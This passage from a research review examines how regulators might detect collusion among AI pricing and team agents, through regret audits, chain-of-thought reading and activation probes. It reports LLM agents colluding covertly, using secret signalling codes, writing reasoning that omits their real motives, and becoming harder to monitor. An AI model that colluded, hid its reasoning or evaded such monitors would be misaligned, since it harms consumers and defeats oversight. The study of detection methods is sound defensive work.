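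1. In each round, the algorithm gives every available price a probability and draws one at random. The seller logs the probabilities, the price drawn and the resulting sales.
2. The auditor uses these records to estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices.
3. For each cost that the seller might plausibly have, the auditor calculates its calibrated regret.
4. The auditor takes the smallest regret across all plausible costs, adds a margin for sampling error, and passes the seller if the total is no more than twice a chosen target r.

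With a cost of c and T rounds of data, the estimated regret is

R(c) = Σ_p max_q (1/T) × Σ_t π_t(p) × [(q − c) × x_t(q) − (p − c) × x_t(p)]

Here π_t(p) is the probability of charging p in round t, and x_t(p) is the auditor's estimate of sales at that price. For each price p, the auditor finds the replacement q that would have earned the most, then adds up the gains.

To estimate sales at each price, the auditor divides the sales in a round by the probability of the price charged, and enters zero for every other price. Suppose a seller charges 1.61 in 1 percent of rounds and serves 58.7 percent of buyers in those rounds. The auditor enters 0.587 / 0.01 = 58.7 for those rounds and zero for the rest, which gives the correct average of 0.587. Because a logged random draw decides when the seller tries 1.61, simultaneous changes in rivals' prices don't distort the estimate. The sellers studied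 by Baek and colleagues lacked this protection and mistook the effect of their rivals' price increases for customer loyalty.

The audit requires no records from rivals and no demand formula, and a seller can pass it regardless of what its rivals do. However, the seller must try every price occasionally. Hartline and colleagues show that a seller can adapt almost any good algorithm to meet this requirement by pricing at random in a small share of rounds. If there are ten prices and each is tried in 1 percent of rounds, that share is 10 percent. The requirement might itself lower prices, since Wu and Zeevi found that sellers who never stop experimenting end up at the competitive price.

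How much data the audit needs is a more serious problem. With k possible prices, a maximum price of p_max, a smallest probability of π_min and an error rate of α, the guarantee requires

T ≥ 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p_max ÷ r)² × (1/π_min + 1)²

T is about 264 billion rounds for ten prices up to 2.50, each used at least 1 percent of the time, with a target of 0.02 and an error rate of 5 percent. This is a worst-case bound, and an auditor could detect a large regret far sooner. After 10,000 rounds, the estimated profit from charging 1.61 in the example would typically be off by about 0.035. But an auditor who relied on so few rounds would lose the formal guarantee. Hartline and colleagues list finding a smaller bound as an open problem.

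### Why the auditor compares prices one by one

A simpler audit is to check whether the seller could have earned more by charging one fixed price throughout, but this misses collusion by a seller with useful private information. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and buyers value each product between 0 and 1. The first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival.

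This earns the first seller about 0.178 per buyer, slightly more than any single price would, so it passes the simpler audit. But if it had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, it would have earned about 0.191. Comparing prices one by one reveals that it was holding back from competing for the better customers. This comparison does not flag innocent variation, such as a hotel charging more on weekdays, if each price is the best one for its day, even if every other hotel in the district does the same.

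The 2025 refinement from Hartline and colleagues drops the rule that sellers must use every price. Some sellers have harmless reasons to avoid certain prices, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. For a price the seller never considered in a round, the auditor now assumes the highest sales consistent with the data. These are the estimated sales at the nearest lower price the seller might have charged or, if there was no such price, sales to every buyer.

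This is still a heavy burden on a seller that never changes its price. If a seller always charges 1.33, the auditor has to allow that every buyer might have bought at 1.32, so the seller fails even though 1.33 is the competitive price. Hartline and colleagues accept this because they think the seller is responsible for supplying enough information to show that it is competing.

Sellers that price badly also fail the audit. Lee's GPT sellers, whose prices drifted far above the monopoly level, would have shown large regret to an auditor who knew their costs, though nothing suggests that they were punishing each other. Hartline and colleagues reply that good pricing algorithms are readily available, so a firm has little legitimate reason to use a bad one. The audit also covers only what happened in the logged rounds. A seller whose program chooses at random between a collusive algorithm and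 a competitive one will pass if the program happens to choose the competitive one.

### How unknown costs hide high prices

The audit's biggest weakness is that it resolves uncertainty about the seller's costs in the seller's favor. Suppose all the sellers in the four-seller market charge the monopoly price of 2.05 (2.054 before rounding), apart from occasional experiments. At a cost of 1.00, each earns 0.201 per round but could earn 0.355 by cutting its price to 1.61, so its regret is 0.154. The table excludes the experiments and sampling error, and shows how the regret changes if the auditor assumes a higher cost.

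| Assumed cost | Most profitable price | Regret from charging 2.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.154 |
| 1.25 | 1.72 | 0.069 |
| 1.50 | 1.87 | 0.016 |
| 1.745 | 2.05 | 0 |
| 2.00 | 2.27 | 0.014 |

A competing seller with a cost of 1.745 would charge the monopoly price, since 2.054 − 0.25 ÷ (1 − 0.191) = 1.745. With a target of 0.02, the pass mark is 0.04, so a seller fails if the auditor can place its cost between 1.00 and 1.25, but passes if the auditor has to allow for costs up to 1.50. The auditor therefore needs a fairly tight upper limit on the seller's cost, but not the exact figure.

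Hartline and colleagues found the same effect with Q-learning sellers that had no memory and so could not punish anyone. The sellers had costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and mostly settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable equilibrium of 0.50 and 0.55. After a million rounds, the first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost and 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. An auditor with a threshold of 0.006 would have flagged the seller using the true cost but cleared it using the assumed one. The algorithm had the correct cost and still arrived at prices that suited a higher one.

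These comparisons used the estimated regret without the safety margin. The sellers experimented in only 1 percent of rounds, spread over 19 prices, so the formula gives a margin of about 150 at an error rate of 5 percent, in a market where no seller could earn more than 1 per round. With the margin included, every seller in the simulation would have failed the test, whatever price it charged.

An authority could narrow the range of costs by investigating the industry, and Hartline and colleagues suggest that third-party pricing tools could log the cost each customer enters. Getting this cost information requires some of the work the audit was meant to avoid, but setting an upper limit on costs is easier than estimating demand for every product in a market.

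### Low regret alongside high prices

Even when costs are known, low regret doesn't always mean competitive prices. Hartline and colleagues prove that two sellers can both charge more than the competitive price in a constant share of rounds, even though neither could have done noticeably better with a single fixed price. This result holds against a large family of common learning algorithms and requires no private information. It is a strong reason to use calibrated regret, which would not vanish for both sellers in such a case.

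The lottery example in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* raises a harder objection, because only one of its two sellers has a large calibrated regret. Hartline and colleagues answer that this seller would fail the audit. If every seller has a calibrated regret near zero, the market must be close to a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by changing any price it uses while the others carry on as before. The audit is therefore much more useful as a rule for every seller in a market than as a test of one suspected seller.

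The answer also depends on how long a round the auditor chooses. Suppose that, of the two sellers without costs who each sell 12 − 3p + p′ units, the second uses software that soon copies whatever the first charges. Both charge 3.00 and earn 18. If a round ends before the software reacts, a cut to 2.50 earns the first seller 18.75, so holding at 3.00 produces regret. If the software reacts almost at once, the cut earns only 17.50, and the seller passes. Colluding sellers would also pass if rounds were long enough to include a rival's punishment, because a punished price cut is unprofitable. With very short rounds, the test catches colluding sellers but also flags a seller that is only taking account of a rival's automatic repricing.

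Xu and colleagues raise a different problem for auctions. Honest bids vary in ways that public information can't explain. If that variation is just noise, it costs honest bidders money and gives them some regret, meaning they could gain by changing strategy. In the simulations, this possible gain was 0.0193 for independent bidders, but only 0.0058 for bidders whose unexplained variation was almost fully coordinated. A bidder that moves in step with its rivals is closer to its best reply than one that moves at random. Any regret threshold lenient enough to pass the honest bidders would therefore pass the coordinated ones too.

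This depends on what causes the unexplained variation. If honest bids vary because bidders know things about their own costs that the auditor doesn't, their true regret may be close to zero, and a strict threshold could still separate the two groups. Xu and colleagues say their auction data make the noise explanation plausible but don't prove it, and they leave the general form of the result as a conjecture.

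### Groups of agents outside markets

Regret can also help detect collusion among agents that are supposed to cooperate. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of language models shared tasks such as transferring hospital patients, assigning software jobs and scheduling meetings. Each agent controlled some decisions, and the team's reward was the sum of its members' rewards. The agents could talk to each other, but the regret measures use only their actions, so an auditor could apply them to agents that exchange no messages.

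Overall regret is how far the team's reward falls short of the best possible. An agent's own regret is how much more it could have earned by changing its action while the others kept theirs. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside a suspected group minus the average inside it. If two suspects each have a regret of 0.10 and the other agents average 0.35, the advantage is 0.25. Low regret is evidence of coordination here, whereas a seller with low regret passes the pricing audit. A competing seller is expected to pursue its own profit, but a team member that always gets its best option may be getting it at the team's expense.

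In the hospital task, Nakamura and colleagues told some groups to increase their own reward without reducing the team's. When a group included the agent that controlled shared resources, overall regret stayed at the level of honest teams, and the coalition advantage was usually positive. A supervisor who watched only the team's results would have missed these groups.

The researchers also gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude, and compared 19 models with and without it. Coalition advantage rose with the channel for 11 models. A language model rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5, and its rating rose by a point or more for only two models. When the instructions told the pair to maximise its joint reward, both counts were 15.

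The 11 cases are weak evidence of spontaneous collusion. If the channel had no effect, about half the models would show an increase by chance, and 11 or more out of 19 would do so about a third of the time. An extra channel also lets two agents coordinate better for honest reasons, such as avoiding duplicate work, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication.

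Their measures also require the auditor to know the team's objective, credit each agent with its share of the reward, and name the suspects in advance. An auditor who instead searched all 1,013 possible groups in a team of ten would always find one with the largest advantage, even if every agent were honest. The auditor would then have to compare that group with the most successful groups in honest teams, which is harder when the task changes from day to day.

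## Reading the agents' written reasoning

Even a complete record of an agent's actions doesn't show why the agent chose them. For example, a seller that passes up a profitable price cut may fear retaliation or may not have noticed the profit. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and an investigator might find the motive in this chain of thought. The investigator could also read one seller's reasoning without its rivals' records or an estimate of anyone's costs.

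Reading an agent's reasoning can reveal collusion only if the model writes out the relevant reasoning and what it writes reflects what drives its price. The reader must also be able to tell collusive reasoning from that of a competitor, who thinks about rivals too.

### Comparing stated causes with observed ones

Researchers call a model's reasoning faithful if it reflects the real causes of the model's behaviour. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, measured faithfulness in the standard pricing market, with two or three copies of the same model competing for 300 rounds. In each round, a seller saw its own last price, its rivals' last prices and its total profit so far, then reasoned step by step and named a price between 0 and 4. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and six smaller open-weight models.

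For the two-seller markets, Lee and Park compared two graphs of causes and effects:

1. To build the stated graph, another language model read each round's reasoning and listed its causal claims, for example that the rival's price affects the seller's profit. A claim that appeared in at least 5 of the 300 rounds became an arrow from cause to effect.
2. To build the behavioural graph, statistical tests searched the records of prices, sales and profits. The main test, Granger causality, draws an arrow from one quantity to another if past values of the first help predict the second better than the second's own past does.
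3. The researchers kept only the four quantities that every model mentioned, which were the seller's own price, sales and profit, and the rival's price.
4. They measured the overlap J, which is the number of pairs linked in both graphs divided by the number linked in either. They also measured φ, the share of the common links whose arrows point the same way.

The faithfulness score combines the two measures:

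C = (3J + 2φ + 1) ÷ 6

GPT-5 had a J of 0.917 and a φ of 0.935, which gives 0.937. Two graphs with nothing in common would score 0.17. (Lee and Park describe a rescaling that would make this zero, but GPT-5's published score doesn't include it.)

A seller can correctly report that it responds to its rival's price without revealing whether it means to match that price or undercut it. Lee and Park therefore measured intent separately. They used a word-based classifier to label each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They labelled each round's price competitive if it was below the rival's last price, cooperative if it was above, and neutral if it was about the same. The intent gap measures how much the proportions of the three labels differ between the reasoning and the prices, from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for no overlap. For example, a seller whose reasoning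 was cooperative in 80 percent of rounds and neutral in 20 percent, but whose prices were cooperative in 20 percent and neutral in 80 percent, would have a gap of 0.28.

| Model | Δ, two sellers | Faithfulness, two sellers | Intent gap, two sellers | Δ, three sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.978 | 0.678 | 0.096 | 0.359 |
| GPT-5 | 0.561 | 0.937 | 0.232 | 0.271 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.370 | 0.861 | 0.029 | 0.185 |
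| Mistral 7B | 0.181 | 0.892 | 0.226 | 0.096 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.298 | 0.856 | 0.333 | −0.548 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.815 | 0.773 | 0.463 | −0.684 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.887 | 0.681 | 0.334 | – |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.134 | 0.699 | 0.411 | −0.585 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.196 | 0.672 | 0.352 | −1.573 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive model and had one of the lowest faithfulness scores. But Llama-3.1 8B scored almost the same, and its sellers often priced below cost. GPT-5 had the highest faithfulness score but kept prices above the Nash level. A regulator who investigated only sellers with low scores would have found one near-cartel and several price wars, and would have missed GPT-5.

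The published two-seller values of Δ are too high. In some rounds they reach 1.161, although two sellers can't earn more on average than the monopoly profit. Lee and Park give Nash and monopoly profits of 0.183 and 0.316, whereas *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* gives 0.223 and 0.338 for the same market. With the second pair, Δ is about 0.79 for Sonnet, 0.30 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Haiku, and it is below zero for Mistral. Sonnet and GPT-5 therefore still look collusive, but Haiku hardly does.

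### What changed with three sellers

Lee and Park report that all three commercial models became less collusive when a third seller joined. Their profit benchmarks for three sellers are nearly right, so after the correction only Sonnet's Δ clearly falls, to about 0.37. GPT-5's barely changes and Haiku's rises to about 0.20. These averages come from six runs per model, and the results vary a great deal between runs. Under one of the two wordings of the instructions, Sonnet's Δ had a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.69.

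The researchers also measured faithfulness in another way. They drew an arrow from one seller to another if the first seller's reasoning mentioned the second's price or strategy often enough, then compared these arrows with the results of Granger tests on the three price records. GPT-5 again scored highest, at 0.594, but the other rankings changed a lot. Sonnet rose from eighth of nine models to third of eight, and Mistral fell from second to last. This disagreement between the two measures suggests that faithfulness is not a stable property of a model.

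The three-seller scores are also inconsistent with the published formula. GPT-5's sellers all mentioned one another in every run, and in five of the six runs the price records showed every seller influencing every other. Under that formula, each of those five runs should have scored a perfect 1, so the average could not be 0.594.

### Why honest reasoning can look unfaithful

When a cartel's prices hardly move, past prices can't help predict changes, so the Granger tests find no influence even if each seller is watching the others closely. A seller might truthfully write that it is holding its price because its rivals are holding theirs, and be scored as unfaithful because nobody cut a price and provoked a response. In one representative three-seller run, Sonnet's prices came close to the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there. In another, its sellers all wrote about each other,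 but the tests found only one of the six possible influences. GPT-5's sellers went through a price war and a recovery, which produced plenty of price movement for the tests to use.

The two-seller score is weak for a different reason, because much of it measures whether the seller understands the market. Of the 12 possible arrows between the four quantities, only three point to the seller's own price and so describe what drives its decision. Most of the others describe how prices affect sales and profits, which a competent seller would mention whether or not it was colluding. The model that extracted causal claims was fairly accurate, finding 119 of the 128 claims in a hand-checked sample and wrongly reporting 18. But in 13 of those 18 errors it named the wrong cause, for instance by attributing an effect of the seller's own price to its rival's. Such errors make it harder to tell whether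 a seller is responding to its rival.

The intent gap compares overall proportions and ignores which rounds they came from, a flaw it shares with tests of single bidders in auctions. A seller would have a gap of zero if it promised cooperation but undercut its rival in odd rounds, and did the opposite in even rounds. Two sellers that both charge 1.92 in every round count as neutral, because neither prices above the other's last price. If Sonnet's sellers spent most rounds at the same high price, their small gap would mean that the classifier also rated most of their reasoning neutral.

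### Two ways for written reasoning to mislead a monitor

An agent's written reasoning may omit the real reason for its price. Lee and Park cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models that used hints planted in their questions mentioned doing so less than 20 percent of the time. A seller could likewise attribute its price to product quality or customer loyalty while actually responding to the threat of a price war, and a monitor that relied on this explanation would clear the seller.

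Accurate reasoning can also mislead if it makes cooperation sound like ordinary business sense. A seller might write that a price cut would bring in customers today, that its rival would respond tomorrow, and that it will therefore hold its price. This is the reward-and-punishment reasoning in Harrington's definition of collusion, but it doesn't mention a deal, a rival's consent or anything improper. Making the written reasoning more faithful would not help, since the seller has already given its real reason.

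Searching the reasoning for suspicious words is a poor way to detect coordination. The GPT-4 sellers studied by Fish and colleagues wrote about avoiding price wars, but a competing seller with thin margins might do the same. Models also misuse the vocabulary of collusion. The DeepSeek sellers in *Who Leads and Who Collects* called near-competitive prices tacit collusion. It is more useful to check whether the seller recognised that a price cut would raise its profit immediately, and whether it held back because of how it expected its rival to respond.

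### Can a reader detect collusion?

Lee and Park show that faithfulness scores don't flag collusion between pricing agents. This is unsurprising, since a seller that colludes and honestly explains why should receive a high score. It is also a much weaker result than the claim in their paper's subtitle, that monitoring the chain of thought cannot detect collusion. Their experiment doesn't test that claim, because nobody read the reasoning and judged whether the sellers were colluding. In their discussion, they write of the Claude models that "a regulator could identify coordination from the reasoning alone", though no anomaly in the faithfulness score would prompt the regulator to look.

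The evidence is thin even for the weaker result. Across the nine models in two-seller markets, the rank correlation between faithfulness and Δ was −0.30. With only nine models, a correlation must be about 0.7 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. With three sellers, the correlation was 0.25 across 48 runs, but those runs came from just eight models. Neither correlation establishes whether faithfulness and Δ are related.

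*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports a more direct test, in which other language models read the sellers' reasoning. The researchers altered the internal activity of a small DeepSeek-R1 model as it wrote, to push it towards competition or collusion. Its Δ ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, but the probability that a language-model judge assigned to collusion stayed between 32 and 34 percent. When the researchers repeated the test with seven judges, none tracked the change in pricing.

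This is stronger evidence against relying on such judges, but the intervention was artificial. Altering a model's internal activity may change its prices without changing its reasoning in a way that wouldn't happen in an unaltered model. The judges also had an easier task in another part of the study. When the instructions explicitly told sellers to collude, the reasoning changed significantly. When the instructions only hinted at collusion, sellers colluded more when told that their thoughts would be monitored, but their reasoning did not look noticeably more or less collusive. Reading the reasoning may therefore catch a firm that explicitly tells its agent to collude but miss one that only hints at it.

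An investigator can get more from the reasoning by testing it. Lee and Park suggest giving the agent hypothetical actions by its rivals and checking whether its explanation still matches what it does. For example, if a seller writes that it will follow any price cut, the investigator can show it a cut and see whether it does. This can also reveal the threats that hold a stable cartel together, which never appear in the price record because no seller cuts its price. Testing takes more computing time than reading, and an agent that recognises the test may change its reasoning. Investigators can also edit the written text, as Fish and colleagues did with their models' notes, to test whether it influences the decision at all.

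### Whether the reasoning will stay visible

A model doesn't always need to write its reasoning down, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why long reasoning usually leaves a written trace in a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. As the model generates each token, information flows only from earlier layers of the network to later ones. To process a result again in the earlier layers, the model has to write it down and read it back. A long enough chain of reasoning, in which each step depends on the last, must therefore pass through the text.

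Tacit collusion may not need a long chain of reasoning. A seller that keeps its last price as long as its rival has done the same makes only one comparison each round, which a model could do without writing anything. Lee and Park instructed their sellers to write out their reasoning, so some of it may have explained the decision without leading to it. The argument from architecture is more reassuring about an agent that has to plan a complicated scheme, such as dividing hundreds of customers among several rivals.

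Models are also getting better at reasoning without text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied this ability alongside a model's ability to control what its written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing, and some architecture changes improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, and training on text produced by other models could both increase control over the written reasoning. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for how easily a model can be monitored, but concludes that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

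Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) support this. In May 2026, the institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 expert interviews, warned that oversight was likely to erode unless someone intervened. The institute then tracked the properties that make models possible to monitor as it tested new models before their release. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. These tests concern AI agents in general, so they don't show how quickly pricing agents are becoming harder to read. But a regulator that based its monitoring on written reasoning might find that reasoning less informative with each new model.

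Penalising a model whenever its reasoning sounds collusive could make this worse, because the model could learn to keep the high price and drop the explanation. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers not to train reasoning to "look nice". It also declines to recommend publishing the reasoning, because public scrutiny would create pressure to sanitise it. Giving a competition authority confidential access would create less of that pressure, but a firm that expected investigators to read its agent's reasoning would still have a motive to choose a model that writes very little.

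## Measuring activity inside the models

Whoever runs a model can record the computation behind its choices, even when the model writes nothing about its reasons. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, each of which produces 5,120 numbers per token. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the model's behaviour, such as whether it is colluding.

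Rose and colleagues built the probes for HELIOS in four steps:

1. They simulated committees in which two of four agents had secret instructions to collude, and recorded each agent's activations at the last token of its public messages, in layers near the middle of the model.
2. They rescaled each number to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. They used logistic regression, a standard classification method, to find the weights that best separated colluders from honest agents, and scaled the weights to a total length of 1.
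4. To score a new agent, they multiplied each of its rescaled activations by the matching weight and added up the results.

Suppose a model had only three activations, with weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0. An agent whose rescaled activations are 1.5, 0.5 and −1.0 would score 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.3. Whether 1.3 is suspicious depends on the scores that honest agents get.

Probes require little extra computation because the model already computes the activations. Commercial systems already use probes to monitor for misuse, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026).

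### Scoring a group whose colluders are unknown

If an investigator suspected one particular group and knew the distributions of scores for honest and colluding agents, the best test would use the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the observed scores if that group is colluding, divided by their probability if nobody is. The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 shows that no other test with the same false-positive rate detects collusion more often.

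Usually the investigator doesn't know which agents to suspect, and even five agents form 26 possible groups of two or more. Rose and colleagues describe two ways to combine the evidence for all the groups. Let x be the scores of all the agents, p_0(x) their probability if nobody colludes, and p_G(x) their probability if group G does. The generalised likelihood ratio uses the group that fits the scores best:

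Λ_max = max_G p_G(x) ÷ p_0(x)

The averaged likelihood ratio gives each group a weight π(G), with the weights adding up to 1:

Λ_avg = Σ_G π(G) × p_G(x) ÷ p_0(x)

Suppose honest scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and colluders' scores average 2 with the same spread. Four agents score 2.5, 1.8, 0.1 and −0.4. These scores are 99 times as probable if the first two agents are colluding as if nobody is, so Λ_max is 99. Averaging this ratio equally over all 11 possible groups gives a Λ_avg of 12. The investigator has to use honest groups to set a different threshold for each test.

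Checking every possible group of agents soon becomes slow, so Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, check only one group of each size. This group contains the agents with the highest scores, and it is always the most suspicious group of its size. With ten agents, a program can sort them by score and compare nine groups instead of 1,013. This saves computing time but doesn't reduce the risk of a false alarm, because the program is still picking the most suspicious of all 1,013 groups.

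HELIOS itself uses five simpler methods. One, Peak Suspicion, takes the highest score in the group, which is 2.5 in the example. Another, Deception Split, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, giving 2.15 − (−0.15) = 2.30. Rose and colleagues prove that both are equivalent to generalised likelihood ratios if the agents' scores are independent and follow a bell curve. Peak Suspicion also assumes that collusion raises only one agent's score, and Deception Split assumes that exactly two of the four agents collude. The scores are unlikely to be independent, because agents in a conversation all read the same messages.

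The Asymmetry Probe feeds Deception Split, along with the average, range and variance of the scores, into a second classifier. Sorted Concatenation orders the agents' full activations from the most to the least suspicious agent, compresses them, and classifies the result. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, without using the scores.

No known test is best for every kind of collusion, because the best test depends on how often agents collude and how much collusion changes their scores. Suppose an investigator has 100 scores from one agent, and honest scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent colludes once and that score rises by 5, the highest score will stand out, since the highest of 100 honest scores is typically about 2.5. But the total rises by only half its standard deviation of 10. If the agent colludes every time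 and each score rises by 0.5, the total rises by five standard deviations, while the highest score is only about 3.

### Accumulating evidence over time

A monitor that repeats an ordinary test after every round will eventually raise a false alarm. To prevent this, Rose and colleagues describe a method that works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a wealth W of 1 and multiplies it after each round by a number E, chosen so that E averages at most 1 if nobody is colluding. It raises an alarm if W reaches 1/α, which is 100 when α is 1 percent. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance of a false alarm is at most α, however long the monitor runs.

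To obtain E from an existing test, the monitor can use the test's p-value p, the chance that an honest group would look at least as suspicious:

E = (1 − p + p × ln p) ÷ [p × (ln p)²]

A p-value of 0.01 gives an E of 4.45, and one of 0.5 gives 0.64. Four consecutive rounds with p-values of 0.01 would raise W to 392 and set off the alarm. But if 20 rounds at 0.5 came first, W would fall to about 0.0001, and it would then take ten rounds at 0.01 to set off the alarm. Older methods such as CUSUM, which are designed to detect changes in behaviour, work better when collusion starts late, though Rose and colleagues note that their guarantees are weaker.

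The guarantee also requires p-values that are correct for honest agents, given everything earlier in the conversation. Rose and colleagues did not run this test. Mohsin and Rahman ran a simpler live alarm, with a threshold that only 1 percent of honest conversations were meant to cross at any point. It caught 93 percent of collusion attempts with a false-positive rate of 0.8 percent. However, the usual method of setting the threshold was unreliable when the agents' instructions had unfamiliar wording. Setting the threshold using conversations with a separate wording brought the false-positive rate to the intended 1 percent, and the alarm then caught 86 percent of attempts.

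### Results on NARCBench

Rose and colleagues tested HELIOS on NARCBench, a set of simulations in three parts. The first part, used for training, has 50 committee decisions, such as which patient should receive a liver, drawn from 17 fields. Two of the four agents first agree in private to push for the worse option, then all four debate in public and vote. The researchers kept the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders visibly coordinated and voted as planned.

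The second part tests the probes on six other kinds of task, including sneaking flawed code past reviewers and slanting a news story. The third is a blackjack game in which one player counts cards and signals to a partner when to bet more. The pair invents a new code for each of 20 sessions. In one session, a question meant sit out, a plain statement meant bet $50, and an enthusiastic remark meant bet $250. In all three parts, the colluders can talk privately beforehand. NARCBench therefore tests whether a monitor can detect coordination without access to those conversations, not whether it can detect coordination between agents that never talk.

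The table shows each method's average AUROC on the held-out tasks and then its AUROC on the card game. The held-out average covers all six tasks for three of the models, but only three for gpt-oss-20b, whose agents produced no usable collusion runs in the other three. The researchers trained the probes only on committees.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
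| Peak Suspicion | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.56 / 0.74 |
| Deception Split | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.40 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.99 |

The best method for each model scored 0.99 or 1.00 on the card game, but an investigator would have to pick a method before seeing these results, and the committee results would not have helped them choose. Four of the five methods scored 1.00 on committees with every model, but only the fifth, Activation Alignment, worked well on gpt-oss-20b's card games. Activation Alignment also did worst on the card games played by DeepSeek-R1.

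A method with a high AUROC can also miss most collusive runs when its false-positive rate is kept low. On the held-out tasks with Llama, the best method caught only 38 percent of collusive runs at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. In the card game, one method caught every collusive session without a false alarm, but there were only 20 honest sessions, so the result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 14 percent. When the group grew to eight Qwen agents, two of them colluding, the best AUROC on the held-out tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.64, although collusion in the card game stayed easy to detect.

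Rose and colleagues also gave the card-game conversations to language-model judges. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 caught 11 of the 20 collusive sessions when shown examples from the committee tasks and all 20 when shown examples of card counting, with no false alarms in either case. Given only a description of the threat, it caught 19 but also flagged 9 of the 20 honest sessions. The conversations therefore contained enough evidence for a capable judge shown what to look for. The probes' advantage was that they didn't need examples of card counting.

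### Detecting an instruction or a decision

In these tests, every colluder had a secret instruction to collude and no honest agent did. The activations at the end of a message depend on everything the model has read, including its private instructions, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent decided to do. This may have happened in the card game, where the probes also picked out a session in which the partner's bets moved strongly against the count. Rose and colleagues found that a probe trained to separate two random halves of the honest agents failed, but this can't rule out the problem, since none of those agents had the instruction.

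Mohsin and Rahman tested whether detectors could distinguish colluding agents from agents that received the collusion instruction and refused to follow it. Their main experiment used committees of three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B. A probe trained by the NARCBench method could not separate colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduced another detector, AcMAS, which flags agents whose activations differ too much from a normal average. Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction of AcMAS did no better, flagging 88 percent of colluders, 85 percent of refusers and 19 percent of agents with no special instruction.

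A probe trained with refusers among the innocent examples distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00, and caught 86 percent of collusion attempts before the vote at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. But each refuser's prompt contained a sentence stating that it had declined, and the probe could have used that sentence. When the researchers removed the instructions and private messages from the text and recomputed the activations, the AUROC fell to 0.61. It fell less with two larger models and in a code-review task, to between 0.75 and 0.80. Some of the drop may come from giving the probe unfamiliar input.

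The probe's lead over text monitors also matters less once the instruction explains most of the probe's success. In 57 percent of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. A classifier that knew every agent's public position in every round caught only 5 percent of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The public discussion contained too little evidence for a better text monitor to close the gap.

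The timing of the measurement can also inflate results. In the committee task, simply flagging any group with a vote for the colluders' option gave an AUROC of 0.990, but this rule can't be applied before the vote. NARCBench scores its committees after the vote.

Mohsin and Rahman tested whether activations also reveal the decision by giving agents identical instructions and letting each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices separated colluders from refusers in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC was still 0.73 after the instructions were gone, so activations contain some information about the decision. The probe was much weaker as an alarm. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, its best version detected 45 percent of attempts in the committee task and 49 percent in code review. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents that had agreed on something in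 private.

The researchers also gave some agents the goal of colluding through training, without mentioning it in any prompt. The probe trained with refusers separated these agents from agents given similar but honest training, with an AUROC of 0.995. However, at its original threshold it also flagged 21 percent of the honestly trained groups. The probe trained on free choices flagged none of the honest groups, but caught only 14 percent of the colluding ones. A probe might also be responding to some other trace of the training, such as the style of the colluders' replies.

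A probe that detects instructions would still be useful against a firm that secretly tells its agent to collude, or a hacker who slips an instruction into the agent's input. It would be much less useful against sellers that arrive at high prices after an ordinary instruction to maximise profit.

### Collusion that nobody requested

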